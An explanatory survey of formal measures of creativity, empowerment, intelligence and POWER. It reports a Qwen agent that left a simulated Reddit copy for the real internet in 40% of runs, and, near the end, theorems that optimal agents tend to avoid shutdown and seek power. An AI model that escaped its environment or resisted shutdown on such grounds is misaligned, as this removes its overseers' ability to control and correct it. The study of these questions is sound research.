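Alan Dorin and Kevin Korb wanted software that could judge its own creativity, so they needed a definition that a program could apply. Their definition, in *Creativity Refined* (2012), leaves out value. It is based on what they call a framework, a procedure with some randomness that generates patterns. Creativity is the introduction and use of a framework that is relatively likely to produce patterns that earlier frameworks were less likely to produce.

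Their example is chair design. The traditional framework nearly always yields a square platform with a leg at each corner. A new framework that often yields a beanbag is creative relative to the traditional one. If beanbags had come first, the platform with legs would have been the creative design. An object is creative only through the framework that produced it, in proportion to the probability that the new framework yields it divided by the probability that the old one does. If the new framework yields a beanbag three times in ten and the old one once in a million, the ratio is 300,000.

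The definition handles some of the hard cases well. In a world of portrait painters, the first random-number generator connected to a screen would count as highly creative, because it is almost certain to produce static and the painters practically never would. A second screen of static would not count, because the framework would already exist, and neither would a long row of encryption boxes that differ only in their keys. A mathematician who invents a new method of proof makes it likely that theorems the older methods would hardly ever reach will be found. This describes mathematical creativity better than a count of saved bits does. But the definition would give the same credit to a new method for producing invalid proofs.

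An agent that maximised the ratio could also cheat. It could toss a coin 1,000 times, write down the result, and build a machine that prints that exact sequence 99 times in 100. Any earlier method, including a random-number generator, would print it with a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰¹, so the ratio would be enormous. The agent could then repeat the process with new tosses. The measure would still reward noise, now in the choice of machine, because Dorin and Korb allow the search that finds a new framework to be uncreative, even uniformly random.

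Dorin and Korb used their definition to steer a program that makes images, and did not propose it as the goal of a powerful agent. A survey of the program's users found that the results agreed with what people call creative. This is good evidence for the definition in a program that can only make images, but an agent that can build any generator has many more ways to score well on it.

### Searching for new behaviour

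In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) reward novelty because aiming straight at a goal can prevent an agent from reaching it. They illustrate this with the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the victim pulls. To escape, the victim has to push their fingers further in, which looks like the wrong direction.

Evolutionary algorithms for robot control keep a population of candidate controllers, select the best by some score, and make altered copies of them. The score usually measures progress towards the objective. Novelty search instead scores a candidate by how far its behaviour is from the most similar behaviours found so far. The student paper *NOVELEAT* describes this score as the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours. If behaviour means the place where the robot stops, a robot that stops 5 metres from each of its k nearest neighbours scores 5, and one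 that stops where many others have stopped scores close to 0.

In one experiment, robots had to find their way through a maze with misleading dead ends. Candidates selected for getting closer to the exit tended to end up in dead ends near it. Novelty search did not select for closeness to the exit, yet it found successful robots in significantly fewer trials. In a second task, it evolved two-legged walkers that went significantly further than those selected for walking far. Lehman and Stanley explain that the number of simple behaviours is limited, so a search that has used them up must move on to more complex ones.

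These results support novelty as a way of finding things, but they depend on a good description of behaviour. Someone had chosen to describe a maze robot by its position. If the description had included every movement of the wheels, the robot could have kept producing new behaviour by shaking on the spot. The choice of description also determines whether the hard cases count as new. Every screen of static and every message from the encryption box is new if described pixel by pixel, but they are all alike if described as "looking at a screen". Similarly, a mathematician's day may be completely unprecedented if the description includes theorems, or the same as every other if it includes only sitting at a desk.

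Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that when there are more possible objects than an agent can ever meet, a measure based on rarity depends completely on how one groups them. When there are few enough to meet them all, the agent eventually visits each equally often and stops learning. A maze helps here because its walls limit the number of places to go, and one of those places is the exit. *NOVELEAT* names large search spaces as a weakness of the method.

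The same paper describes an experiment by Woolley and Stanley with images from Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they like. Woolley and Stanley used an algorithm to evolve the same pictures again, with each finished picture as its objective, but the results did not match the originals. This is evidence against fixed objectives but not against using judges to guide the search, since visitors judged the pictures at every step.

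### Creativity scores for language models

Developers of language models face the same choice, because training a model to give answers that people prefer tends to make its answers more alike. *Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada et al., 2025) adds scores for novelty, diversity, surprise and quality to the training objective. Its data set contains more than 200,000 rated human responses from over 30 psychological tests of creativity. The trained models did better than strong alternatives, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, in both automatic and human evaluations, and their answers were more novel, diverse and surprising without a loss of quality.

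*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung et al., 2025) used a simpler signal. The method trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse story, and gives more weight to a good story if it differs from the others written for the same prompt. A model with 8 billion parameters produced stories about as diverse as a human-written collection, with quality close to that of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

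Both studies show that a creativity score can work as a training target. The scores measured how much a text differed from others and how good people thought it was, so the training follows the standard definition of creativity, including its reliance on a judge. Neither study tested the models outside writing and similar tasks, so neither shows whether such training increases general capacity to achieve goals.

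Some systems also use a language model to judge which task would be interesting to learn next, on the grounds that it has absorbed human ideas of what is worthwhile. Herrmann and Schmidhuber grant that this works in practice. They doubt that it will carry over to fields people have not explored, because what teaches a human something new may teach a machine nothing, and current models have no special ability to predict what they are about to learn.

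### Is creativity just capacity?

If creativity amounted to general capacity, a measure of one would also measure the other. Schmidhuber gives a reason to expect the two to be closely connected. A regularity that explains the past usually helps to predict the future, so any system with future goals has a reason to compress its history. In some of his experiments, curiosity rewards helped agents collect ordinary rewards faster.

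But compression progress measures a change in knowledge, while capacity depends on how much knowledge an agent has. An agent that already understood its surroundings perfectly could plan as well as anyone, yet it would earn no further reward. To earn more, it would have to go somewhere less familiar, even if it could achieve less there. Capacity also depends on resources, so a prisoner may make discoveries and still be unable to leave the cell.

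The physicist David Deutsch makes the strongest case that creativity leads to general capacity. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that the ability to create explanations sets people apart. A good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for what it explains. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a good explanation of the seasons, because changing its details would spoil the prediction that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons. The Greek myth that winter comes from a goddess's sadness is a bad one, because another god or mood would explain winter equally well. Deutsch holds that anything the laws of physics allow is achievable with the right knowledge. He also defines wealth as the repertoire of physical transformations that people can cause, which is close to general capacity.

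On this view, creating explanations is the way to become able to do almost anything. Using an explanation still takes time and materials, so even creativity in Deutsch's sense is a source of capacity, not the same thing as capacity. He also doesn't offer a quantity to maximise. In the essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), he argues that producing this ability will take a new philosophical theory of how minds create explanations, and that nobody can do it by writing a specification or testing a program's outputs. Brainard's *What is Creativity?* reaches a partly similar position from case studies in art and science, describing creativity as a kind of successful exploration that is essentially non-formulaic. If either is right, an agent that maximises a fixed creativity score is maximising something other than creativity.

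In *Addressing the "Why?" in Computational Creativity* (2017), Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton observe that asking why a creative program made a particular thing usually leads back to its programmer. They look for value that belongs to the agent itself, and find it in the agent's need to keep itself going in a world that might destroy it. They consider empowerment, which measures how far an agent's actions control what it later senses, as a possible way to quantify this value. A new behaviour would then be valuable if it preserved or increased that control.

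This account defines the value half of the standard definition of creativity without a human judge. Static is worthless because watching it gives the agent no control over anything. The encryption box is also worthless unless the agent can use the key. But the account explains creative value in terms of capacity, so a designer who adopts it has to measure capacity first.

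## Empowerment, or how far an agent's actions control what it senses

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton borrowed empowerment from earlier work on animals and robots. In their 2005 paper *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a utility function that would suit any creature or machine, so that nobody had to design a new one for each case. A bacterium does better where there is more sugar, a chimpanzee with higher status, and a person with more money. Each of these different advantages gives its holder more options. Strategy in the board game Othello had similarly improved when players learned to value "mobility", the number of moves open to them.

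Klyubin and colleagues measured how much an agent's actions affect what it later senses. Counting actions would be too crude, because several actions can have the same result and one action can have several. Turning a page with either hand has the same result if only the page counts, but not if the agent also feels its hands move. A neurosurgeon may discover that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but this does not count as control if the patient never perceives any effect. The measure depends only on how the agent's actuators (the parts it acts with) affect its sensors, so it needs no outside view of the world.

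### The definition and some worked values

Empowerment is the capacity, in Shannon's sense, of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

A is the action, S is the later sensor reading, and I(A; S) is their mutual information, the number of bits the reading gives about the action. The world and the agent's body determine p(s|a), the probability of each reading after each action. These probabilities usually differ between situations, so each situation has its own empowerment value. Only p(a), the probability of choosing each action, can vary, and the formula uses the p(a) that maximises I(A; S).

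Because empowerment is a maximum over p(a), it measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. An agent that always sits still has the same empowerment as an identical agent that moves around, when both are in the same place. The best p(a) serves only to calculate the value, so even an agent that maximises empowerment need not choose its actions according to it.

If every action has one certain result and there are k distinguishable results, empowerment is log₂ k bits, a maximum the agent reaches by making all k results equally likely. Noise lowers empowerment. The faulty lamp switch described earlier, which goes wrong 1% of the time, gives 0.92 bits. If it goes wrong 10% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and empowerment falls to 0.53 bits, although someone who wants the lamp on still succeeds nine times in ten.

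Many actions matter only in combination, so Klyubin and colleagues defined n-step empowerment, which treats a sequence of n actions as a single action and considers only the sensor reading after the last one. For example, an agent that senses its position on an open grid, and can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put, has 25 possible two-step sequences. These lead to only 13 different cells, because some sequences, such as left-then-up and up-then-left, end in the same place. In the corner of a walled grid, the agent can reach only 6 cells in two steps.

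| Situation | Calculation | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Every action has the same result | log₂ 1 | 0 |
| Perfect two-way switch | log₂ 2 | 1 |
| Two-way switch that fails 10% of the time | 1 − 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Open grid, one step | log₂ 5 | 2.32 |
| Open grid, two steps | log₂ 13 | 3.70 |
| Corner of a walled grid, two steps | log₂ 6 | 2.58 |

Empowerment can also depend on what the agent knows. Suppose a coin toss decides whether setting a switch to "up" turns a lamp on or off. An agent that doesn't know the result has no empowerment over the lamp, because the lamp is equally likely to be on whichever way it sets the switch. An agent that knows the result has 1 bit of empowerment. Suppose instead that a sign shows the result just before the agent touches the switch. The original n-step definition requires the agent to choose its whole action sequence in advance, so its empowerment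 is still zero. A later version lets the agent react to what it observes along the way, which raises its empowerment to 1 bit. It replaces mutual information with directed information, which sums over all steps the information the actions so far provide about each new observation, beyond what earlier observations already provided.

### Finding the maximum

When results are certain, calculating empowerment only takes counting. With noise, the usual method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm of 1972, which improves p(a) in rounds:

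1. Give every action the same probability.
2. Work out how likely each sensor reading is overall, given those probabilities.
3. Score each action by how far its own readings depart from that overall pattern. The score is d(a) = Σ p(s|a) × log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)], summed over the readings s.
4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
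5. Repeat from step 2 until the average score stops rising. That average is the empowerment.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives an example of why the probabilities need adjusting. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If it chooses among them equally, the mutual information is only 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always the same. In step 3, the last action scores 6.64 and each of the others about 0.01. After one round, the last action has probability ½ and the others share the rest. The mutual information is then 1 bit, which is correct for an agent that can choose between two states.

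The calculation takes more rounds when the results of actions are noisy. Suppose pressing a button opens a door half the time, and the door never opens otherwise. Starting with equal probabilities of pressing and not pressing gives 0.311 bits. The next round gives 0.317, and the value settles at 0.322, where the agent presses the button 40% of the time.

Empowerment takes a lot of computation because there are so many action sequences. Five actions over ten steps make nearly ten million sequences, and the computation in Jung and colleagues' version grows with the square of that number. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) rejects Blahut–Arimoto as too slow for a robot that has to calculate while it moves, and proposes a faster substitute.

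### Boxes, mazes and evolved senses

The first experiments used small grids, where the values are easy to check. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv put a box on an open grid and calculated 5-step empowerment for every cell around it. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether it could sense its position.

| 5-step empowerment (bits) | Box will not move | Agent can push the box |
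|---|---|---|
| Agent senses only its own position | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.93 everywhere |
| Agent also senses the box | 5.86 to 5.93 | 5.93 to 7.79 |

An immovable box lowers empowerment nearby because it blocks some of the 61 cells that the agent could otherwise reach. A pushable box raises it because the agent can produce many combinations of its own position and the box's. Klyubin and colleagues put nothing about boxes into the formula, which is good evidence that it detects useful features of a world without having them specified in advance. But when the agent could push the box and not sense it, the box had no effect on empowerment, so the increase near the box depended on the sensor that the experimenters chose.

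They also studied a 10 × 10 maze. Within five steps, an agent could reach 11 cells from the worst positions and 46 from the best. Cells with high 10-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to every other cell, even though the calculation covered only ten steps. Such a cell is therefore a good place for an agent to wait before it learns its destination. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field, warn that this link between short-range empowerment and distances across the whole world cannot hold in general. It fails, for instance, when a pushable box is too far away to reach within the steps calculated. They knew of no account of the kinds of world in which the link holds.

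In another experiment, Klyubin and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to design the agent's sensor. The agent moved on an infinite grid with a signal source at the centre. The sensor could sample the signal at up to 20 nearby points, and it reported which point had the strongest signal. The algorithm kept the layouts with the highest 4-step empowerment, minus a tiny penalty for each point, and nothing specified what the sensor should measure. For an agent that started at the source, the best layouts recorded its displacement from the source and gave an empowerment of 4.32 bits, the maximum for a sensor with 20 possible readings. For an agent that started 20 cells away along each axis, the best layouts recorded only the direction of the source and gave 2.81 bits.

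### Balancing a pole without being asked to

A robot's position can vary continuously. Without noise, every slightly different push would lead to a measurably different position, and empowerment could be infinite. Jung and colleagues therefore added random noise to their simulations. Two pushes then count as different only to the extent that their results can be told apart despite the noise.

The simplest test system was a pole hanging from a motor too weak to lift it in one go. Control engineers usually reward the agent for getting the pole upright, but this agent had no reward. It knew the physics, could apply five levels of torque, and always took the action that led to the state with the highest 3-step empowerment, calculated from the 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible action sequences. It swung the pole back and forth to build up energy, pushed it upright and kept it there, almost as directly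 as a controller optimised to get the pole upright as fast as possible. Empowerment is probably higher near the top because gravity magnifies the effect of a small push there, so different sequences end in very different states. Near the bottom, gravity pulls the pole back to the same place.

The same method kept a simulated bicycle upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting angles. Once the bicycle has fallen, every action has the same result, so its empowerment is zero. The method also made a two-jointed "gymnast" swing up from a bar into a handstand and stay there.

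The designers contributed more to these results than the absence of a stated goal suggests. Jung and colleagues looked for the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect in each task, and they report knowing no better way than trial and error to choose the horizon, the noise and the step length together. The gymnast needed a horizon of five steps instead of three. It had to find its own way up into a handstand, but one of its three actions was a ready-made controller designed to keep it balanced there.

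The ranking of states by empowerment also depends on the motor's power. Salge and colleagues describe a faster method that treats the physics as locally linear and the noise as bell-shaped. The link from actions to readings then splits into independent channels. A channel of strength g contributes ½ log₂(1 + gP) bits when it receives power P, and the method divides a limited supply of power among the channels to get the highest total. Suppose state X has one channel of strength 8 and state Y has two of strength 4. With a total power of 0.5, X has 1.16 bits and Y has 1.00. With a power of 2, X has 2.04 bits and Y has 2.32, so the ranking reverses. A similar reversal happened with the pendulum, where an agent with enough power left the pole hanging because it could easily get anywhere else from there.

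Choosing the next state with the highest empowerment also happened to suit the swinging pole. In a maze, an agent that chooses this way will stop at the first local peak, because it can stand still there. The pole can't stop at will, and its momentum sometimes carried it through states of low empowerment to a higher peak. Salge and colleagues point out that empowerment is not a true value function, so this method gives no guarantee about the long run, and they leave open which systems it works in.

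In a further test, the agent had to learn the physics of the pendulum as it went along. It settled into balancing the pole after 3 attempts of 500 steps each. RMAX, a standard learning algorithm rewarded for reaching the upright position, needed between 23 and 165 attempts, depending on how finely it divided up the possible states. RMAX eventually did better by the measure it was optimising. It was slower to start partly because it had to discover the reward as well as the physics and used a cruder model. The empowerment agent also received a bonus for actions whose results it could not yet predict. It needed a bonus of this kind because empowerment alone gives no reason to explore. An agent with high empowerment where it stands can stay there even if it knows little about its surroundings.

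Jung and colleagues acknowledge that an agent maximising empowerment would not hold the pole at a slant, even if somebody wanted it to. They consider balancing upright the natural task for this system, and note that all their tasks involve staying away from states where nothing further is possible. The experiments are good evidence that empowerment can replace a hand-written goal in tasks like these, but much weaker evidence that it can do so when success means reaching a particular state that offers no special freedom.

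### Learning to estimate it

Blahut–Arimoto requires p(s|a) and has to go through every sequence of actions, which is infeasible for an agent that sees through a camera or acts by writing text. One remedy is to keep only the few sequences that contribute most to empowerment and extend them into longer ones. Most later work instead trains neural networks to estimate empowerment.

Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende introduced one such method in 2015. They train a second network to guess, from the result, which action the agent took. If q(a|s) is the probability that the guesser gives to the true action, then

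I(A; S) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q(a|s)

where H(A) is the entropy of the action. The right-hand side is a variational lower bound, meaning that better guessing can raise it towards the true value but never above it. Take the switch that fails 10% of the time, used equally in both positions. A guesser that is 90% confident in what the lamp shows gives 0.53 bits, the exact value. One that is only 70% confident gives 0.36 bits. The agent can then adjust how it chooses actions to raise the bound further. A low estimate may therefore mean that the agent has little control, or only that the guesser is poor.

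Skill discovery applies the same idea to whole patterns of behaviour. The agent might have 16 numbered skills, which it learns to perform so that an observer can tell from the resulting states which one it is using. If the observer is always right and the agent uses all 16 equally, the skills carry 4 bits. The numbers are arbitrary, so it doesn't matter which skill gets which number. The score doesn't depend on whether the skills are useful, so 16 distinguishable ways of lying on the floor would earn the same 4 bits as 16 ways of moving around.

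Other methods use a successor representation, a forecast of how often an agent will visit each state in the future, with later visits counting for less. If the forecast changes a lot once the agent's present action is known, the action has a lot of influence. Vivek Myers and colleagues (2024) trained networks to make this comparison by having them pick out the state that actually followed when it was mixed in with states from other histories. They wanted to assist people, but the estimate works for any agent.

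### Language models that browse and call tools

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adapts this method to language models that browse websites and use software tools. It aims to measure general ability without requiring anyone to write test tasks and mark the answers. The estimator uses a record of what the agent read and did to compare two forecasts of a randomly chosen later observation, one based on the present observation alone and one that also uses the agent's action.

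These forecasts reflect the agent's own behaviour, so the resulting estimate measures the influence it actually exerts, which Song and colleagues call effective empowerment. This depends on both the agent's skill and the openness of its situation, whereas the original measure assumes the best possible choice of actions. The estimates had rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94 with exact values in text versions of a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason in writing before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. Agents with more effective empowerment also tended to earn more reward.

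The results on realistic tasks were mixed. On copies of real websites, empowerment rose with task reward in three of the four areas tested. The fourth, online shopping, showed no clear relation, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices. In an airline customer-service test, three models of increasing size ranked in the same order by empowerment and by reward, though two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six.

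The failures are more informative. A Qwen model did badly on a copy of Reddit but had high empowerment. In 40% of its runs, it left the copy for the real internet, where it visited many different pages unrelated to its task. In a retail customer-service test that every model nearly always failed, the smaller models had higher empowerment. They invented invalid commands and got back many different error messages.

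Song and colleagues also required an agent to find a username and password before it could administer a shop's website. The estimate averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones, although logging in earned no reward. True mutual information is never negative, so the second figure also roughly indicates the estimator's error. Song and colleagues still found the gap large enough to suggest using the measure to detect when an agent gains access to something important, without listing every such event beforehand.

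### Being influenced in return

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) reverses the direction of the channel, defining plasticity as the amount of information that an agent's observations carry into its later actions. An agent that always does the same thing has no plasticity. Because the agent's observations are the environment's outputs and its actions are the environment's inputs, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. In two-player poker, where each player is the other's environment, Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment.

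Abel and colleagues prove that an agent cannot maximise both its control over what it observes and the new information it gets from observing. Over any one stretch of time, the sum of the two cannot exceed a limit set by the number of steps, possible actions and possible observations. With two actions and two observations, the limit is about one bit per step. They illustrate the conflict with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lamp and a lever. In the first room, the lamp changes at random and the lever does nothing. The lever works some of the time in the middle rooms and controls the lamp completely in the last. The mouse gets the most new information in the first room and the most control in the last. It can move back and forth between them, but it cannot get the most of both at the same time.

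An agent that maximised only empowerment would have a reason to stay in the last room, where it can learn nothing new from the lamp. This is a drawback for an agent meant to cope with whatever goals come up, since it may need to find things out first. But plasticity is not the same as learning. A mouse that pressed the lever whenever a random lamp came on would have plenty of plasticity and would have learned nothing. An agent exploring a maze with fixed walls has no plasticity by this definition, because its own moves determine everything it sees. Abel and colleagues suggest that a version based on the agent's memory or beliefs, instead of its actions, would handle the maze case.

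When several agents share an environment, each one's empowerment depends on what the others do. Salge and colleagues report a simulation by Philippe Capdepuy in which agents could sense only how crowded each direction was. An agent alone in empty space had nothing to sense, and one in a dense crowd could not move. Agents evolved to maximise their own empowerment settled into regular structures between these extremes. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) extends the formula to groups, since the single-agent version does not apply to them directly.

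### Every difference counts the same

Empowerment is well defined once the actions, sensors and horizon are fixed, and its formula contains no goals. Klyubin and colleagues regard this as its main advantage, because nobody has to say what any state means. But without goals, the measure also gives no way to distinguish an important difference from a trivial one. In their own example, evolution guided by empowerment would remove the eyes of a creature that lived in total darkness. If the creature could make a flash of light, evolution would keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful.

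Jung and colleagues simulated a taxi that drives round a small grid, picks up a passenger and delivers them. The taxi's empowerment is generally high in the centre of the grid and low in the corners, but it also rises around the waiting passenger and, once the passenger is on board, around the destination. A designer would choose the same two places as subgoals, which makes it easy to overlook another cause of the rise at the destination. After each delivery the simulation puts the taxi back in the centre of the grid, and Jung and colleagues explain that this jump accounts for part of the rise. The formula counts the jump, like the passenger's arrival, as something the taxi can bring about.

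A prisoner with a 40-key typewriter and time to type 1,000 characters can produce any of 40¹⁰⁰⁰ texts, which gives an empowerment of about 5,322 bits. Someone who can travel to any of a million places but has nothing to write with has about 20 bits. If an agent had to choose between these two situations, maximising empowerment would lead it to stay in the cell with the typewriter.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a general result of this kind for a machine that tries to raise a person's empowerment. An interface that lets the person achieve every one of their possible goals can leave them with far less empowerment than one that gives them unlimited influence over details irrelevant to all of those goals.

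A designer can fix any single case by changing the sensor. If the sensor records only which building the prisoner is in, the typewriter adds nothing and the open door is worth 20 bits. But to choose that sensor, the designer must already know that the building matters and the text does not, which would be false for a prisoner who wants to write a novel.

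## Average success over many goals

Empowerment ranks the prisoner's typewriter above the open door because its formula contains no goals. Other measures start from a collection of goals and average an agent's success over them. A difference that doesn't affect success at any of the goals then adds nothing to the score, but someone has to choose the goals and weight them.

### Universal intelligence

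Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence and summed up what they share as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wanted to measure success itself rather than the particular abilities that produce it, such as memory or reasoning. In their model, the agent receives a reward signal from the environment, so it doesn't need to understand language, just as a dog can't be told a goal in words. Each environment therefore includes its own goal. For example, an office that rewards a robot for collecting cans and an identical office that rewards it for standing still count as different environments.

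The universal intelligence of a policy π is

Υ(π) = sum over all μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Each μ is an environment that a computer program could simulate, with a total reward of at most 1. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The weights have to shrink because there are infinitely many environments. K, and therefore the score, also depends on the programming language.

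Suppose one environment gives a reward of 0.01 for each of 100 presses of the left button, and another gives the same reward for the right button. A policy that always presses left scores 1 in the first and 0 in the second. A policy that tries left once, and switches to right if it gets no reward, scores 1 and 0.99. The measure therefore gives higher scores to policies that learn. Legg and Hutter identified intelligence with learning as quickly as the problem allows, because an agent that solves a hard problem immediately may only be showing experience, and one that solves it eventually may only have tried every answer.

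Universal intelligence is a property of an agent's policy, so it measures the agent's skill and not how many options its situation leaves open. Opening a prisoner's cell door, for example, doesn't change the prisoner's universal intelligence. An agent that maximised this score would seek money or computers only if they helped it run a better policy.

The score is hard to use in practice because it is only asymptotically computable, so a program can get closer and closer to its value but never finish calculating it (Legg and Veness, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, 2011). *Universal Intelligence* justifies the weights by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects this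 use of Occam's razor. Even if simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, success at simpler tasks may not matter more. Under these weights, a task that takes 100 more bits to describe counts for about 10³⁰ times less, however much people care about it.

### POWER and its two corrections

Turner and colleagues average over goals to measure a situation instead. They take the average of optimal value over a goal distribution and correct it in two ways:

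POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s under the reward function R, and γ is the discount rate. The first correction subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state. The agent receives that reward whatever it does next, so the reward does not measure the agent's control over the future.

The factor (1 − γ)/γ corrects for the greater weight that a higher γ gives to future rewards. Suppose an agent is stuck forever in a state whose reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, averaging 0.5. Its average optimal value is 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1, although the agent has no more control at a higher γ. POWER is 0.5 in both cases, since (0.1/0.9) × (5 − 0.5) and (0.01/0.99) × (50 − 0.5) both equal 0.5.

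Suppose the agent can move in one step to any of k permanent outcomes, whose rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. It will choose the outcome with the highest reward, so its POWER is the average of the highest of k random rewards. The chance that all k rewards are below x is xᵏ, so this average is k/(k + 1).

| Permanent outcomes | POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
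| 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 3.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 9.97 |

Each new outcome adds less POWER than the one before, because a random goal probably already has a good outcome available. Empowerment keeps rising by one bit whenever the number of outcomes doubles.

Partial access to a state also raises an agent's POWER, but by less than full access would. Suppose an agent can stay where it is or visit a second state that immediately sends it back. Even if it prefers the second state, it can be there only every other step. With γ close to 1, its POWER is 7/12, between the values for one permanent outcome and for two.

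Turner and colleagues argue that POWER handles some cases better than empowerment because it counts rewards along the way. For example, suppose a traveller can take the coast road or the mountain road, and can end up at a harbour or a castle. In one country, the coast road leads only to the harbour and the mountain road only to the castle. In another, each road leads to both places. Empowerment is 1 bit in both countries, whether measured after the first step or the second. But a traveller who wants to see the coast and finish at the castle can do so only in the second country, and POWER reflects this.

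POWER assumes the best possible policy, which can overstate what an agent can do. Turner and colleagues note that some policy would have a person buy the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't say that person has the power to win the lottery. They therefore also define a version that uses the policy the agent would actually follow for each goal, so it measures skill and openness together. In their example there are five permanent outcomes, two of which are practically impossible to find by trial and error. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of ½, one that knows how to reach the three easy outcomes has ¾, and one that can reach all five has 5/6.

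### Why most reward functions favour open options

If the goal distribution contains only the goal of being switched off, then being switched off has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues nevertheless prove that some states have more POWER than others for "most" distributions, and that some actions are optimal for "most" reward functions.

"Most" has a special sense here. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off or enter a room, where it must stay permanently at a desk or a window. Rewards of 5, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Switching off gets the 5 in two of them, and the desk or the window gets it in the other four, so entering the room is optimal twice as often. An action is optimal for most reward functions if, for every possible set of rewards, it is optimal in at least as many assignments as the alternative.

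The proof uses a symmetry of the environment:

1. Take any reward function that makes switching off strictly better than entering the room.
2. Swap the rewards for being off and for sitting at the desk.
3. The desk now has a higher reward than being off, so entering the room is strictly better.
4. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so at least as many reward functions favour the room as favour switching off.

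The swap does not take every vote away from the room. If the window has the highest reward, it still does after the swap, so the room keeps that vote. For larger environments, Turner and colleagues list, for each action, how often each policy the agent could then follow would visit each state. If the list for one action contains a relabelled copy of the list for another, and the agent cannot reach the same states in some other way, the first action wins or ties the vote. A similar argument shows that states with more options have more POWER for most goal distributions.

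This result holds at every discount rate, but only if the match is exact, including the states the agent passes through on the way. Suppose the agent must walk through two corridors to reach the room, and the only non-zero reward is a penalty of −1 in one state. A penalty in either corridor makes switching off better, while a penalty for being off makes the room better. A penalty at the desk or the window makes no difference, because the agent can choose the other one. Switching off is therefore better for two of these reward functions, and the room is better for one.

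When γ is close to 1, the corridors matter much less because the agent will spend almost all its time elsewhere. Turner and colleagues prove their broader theorem for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1, so only the states or cycles in which an agent can remain forever matter. In the corridor example, the two votes against the room become ties and the room wins one vote to none. The effect is larger with more outcomes. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off or enter a corridor that leads to 99 other permanent outcomes, and all rewards are independent and identically distributed. An agent that maximises only the next step's reward will switch itself off half the time, but one that maximises only long-run average reward will do so one time in a hundred.

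The theorems apply to shutdown, which many models represent as a single state that the agent can never leave. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who moves towards a nearby ghost dies and stays at the "game over" screen, while a player who moves away can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's normal score. The result does not mean that agents avoid every state in which they could remain forever, because they can pass through some of these states on the way to others, as a robot does when it crosses the middle of a room where it could have stood still.

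The theorems have several limits. The vote compares only two options at a time, so the reward functions that rank A above B need not be the ones that rank B above C. It also gives every reassignment of the rewards equal weight. A permutation-invariant goal distribution, which treats all outcomes alike in advance, must agree with the vote, but one that favours certain outcomes may not. Turner and colleagues assume a finite number of states, an agent that fully observes its state, and an optimal policy. They state that they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

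### Agents that do not choose optimally

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of an optimal policy. The symmetry argument needs only a decision-maker that is retargetable, meaning that a change in some parameter can move its choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. The parameter may be a reward function, but it doesn't have to be. One example in the paper is a decision-maker that takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It has no goals and makes no plans, yet five of its six settings lead to B. A decision-maker that always chooses A, regardless of the parameter, is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

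*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, adds that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. Turner also argues that useful methods for training AI are often retargetable, which is plausible because developers want to use the same method for many tasks. However, the theorem describes how choices vary across settings, so it doesn't show which setting a developer will end up with.

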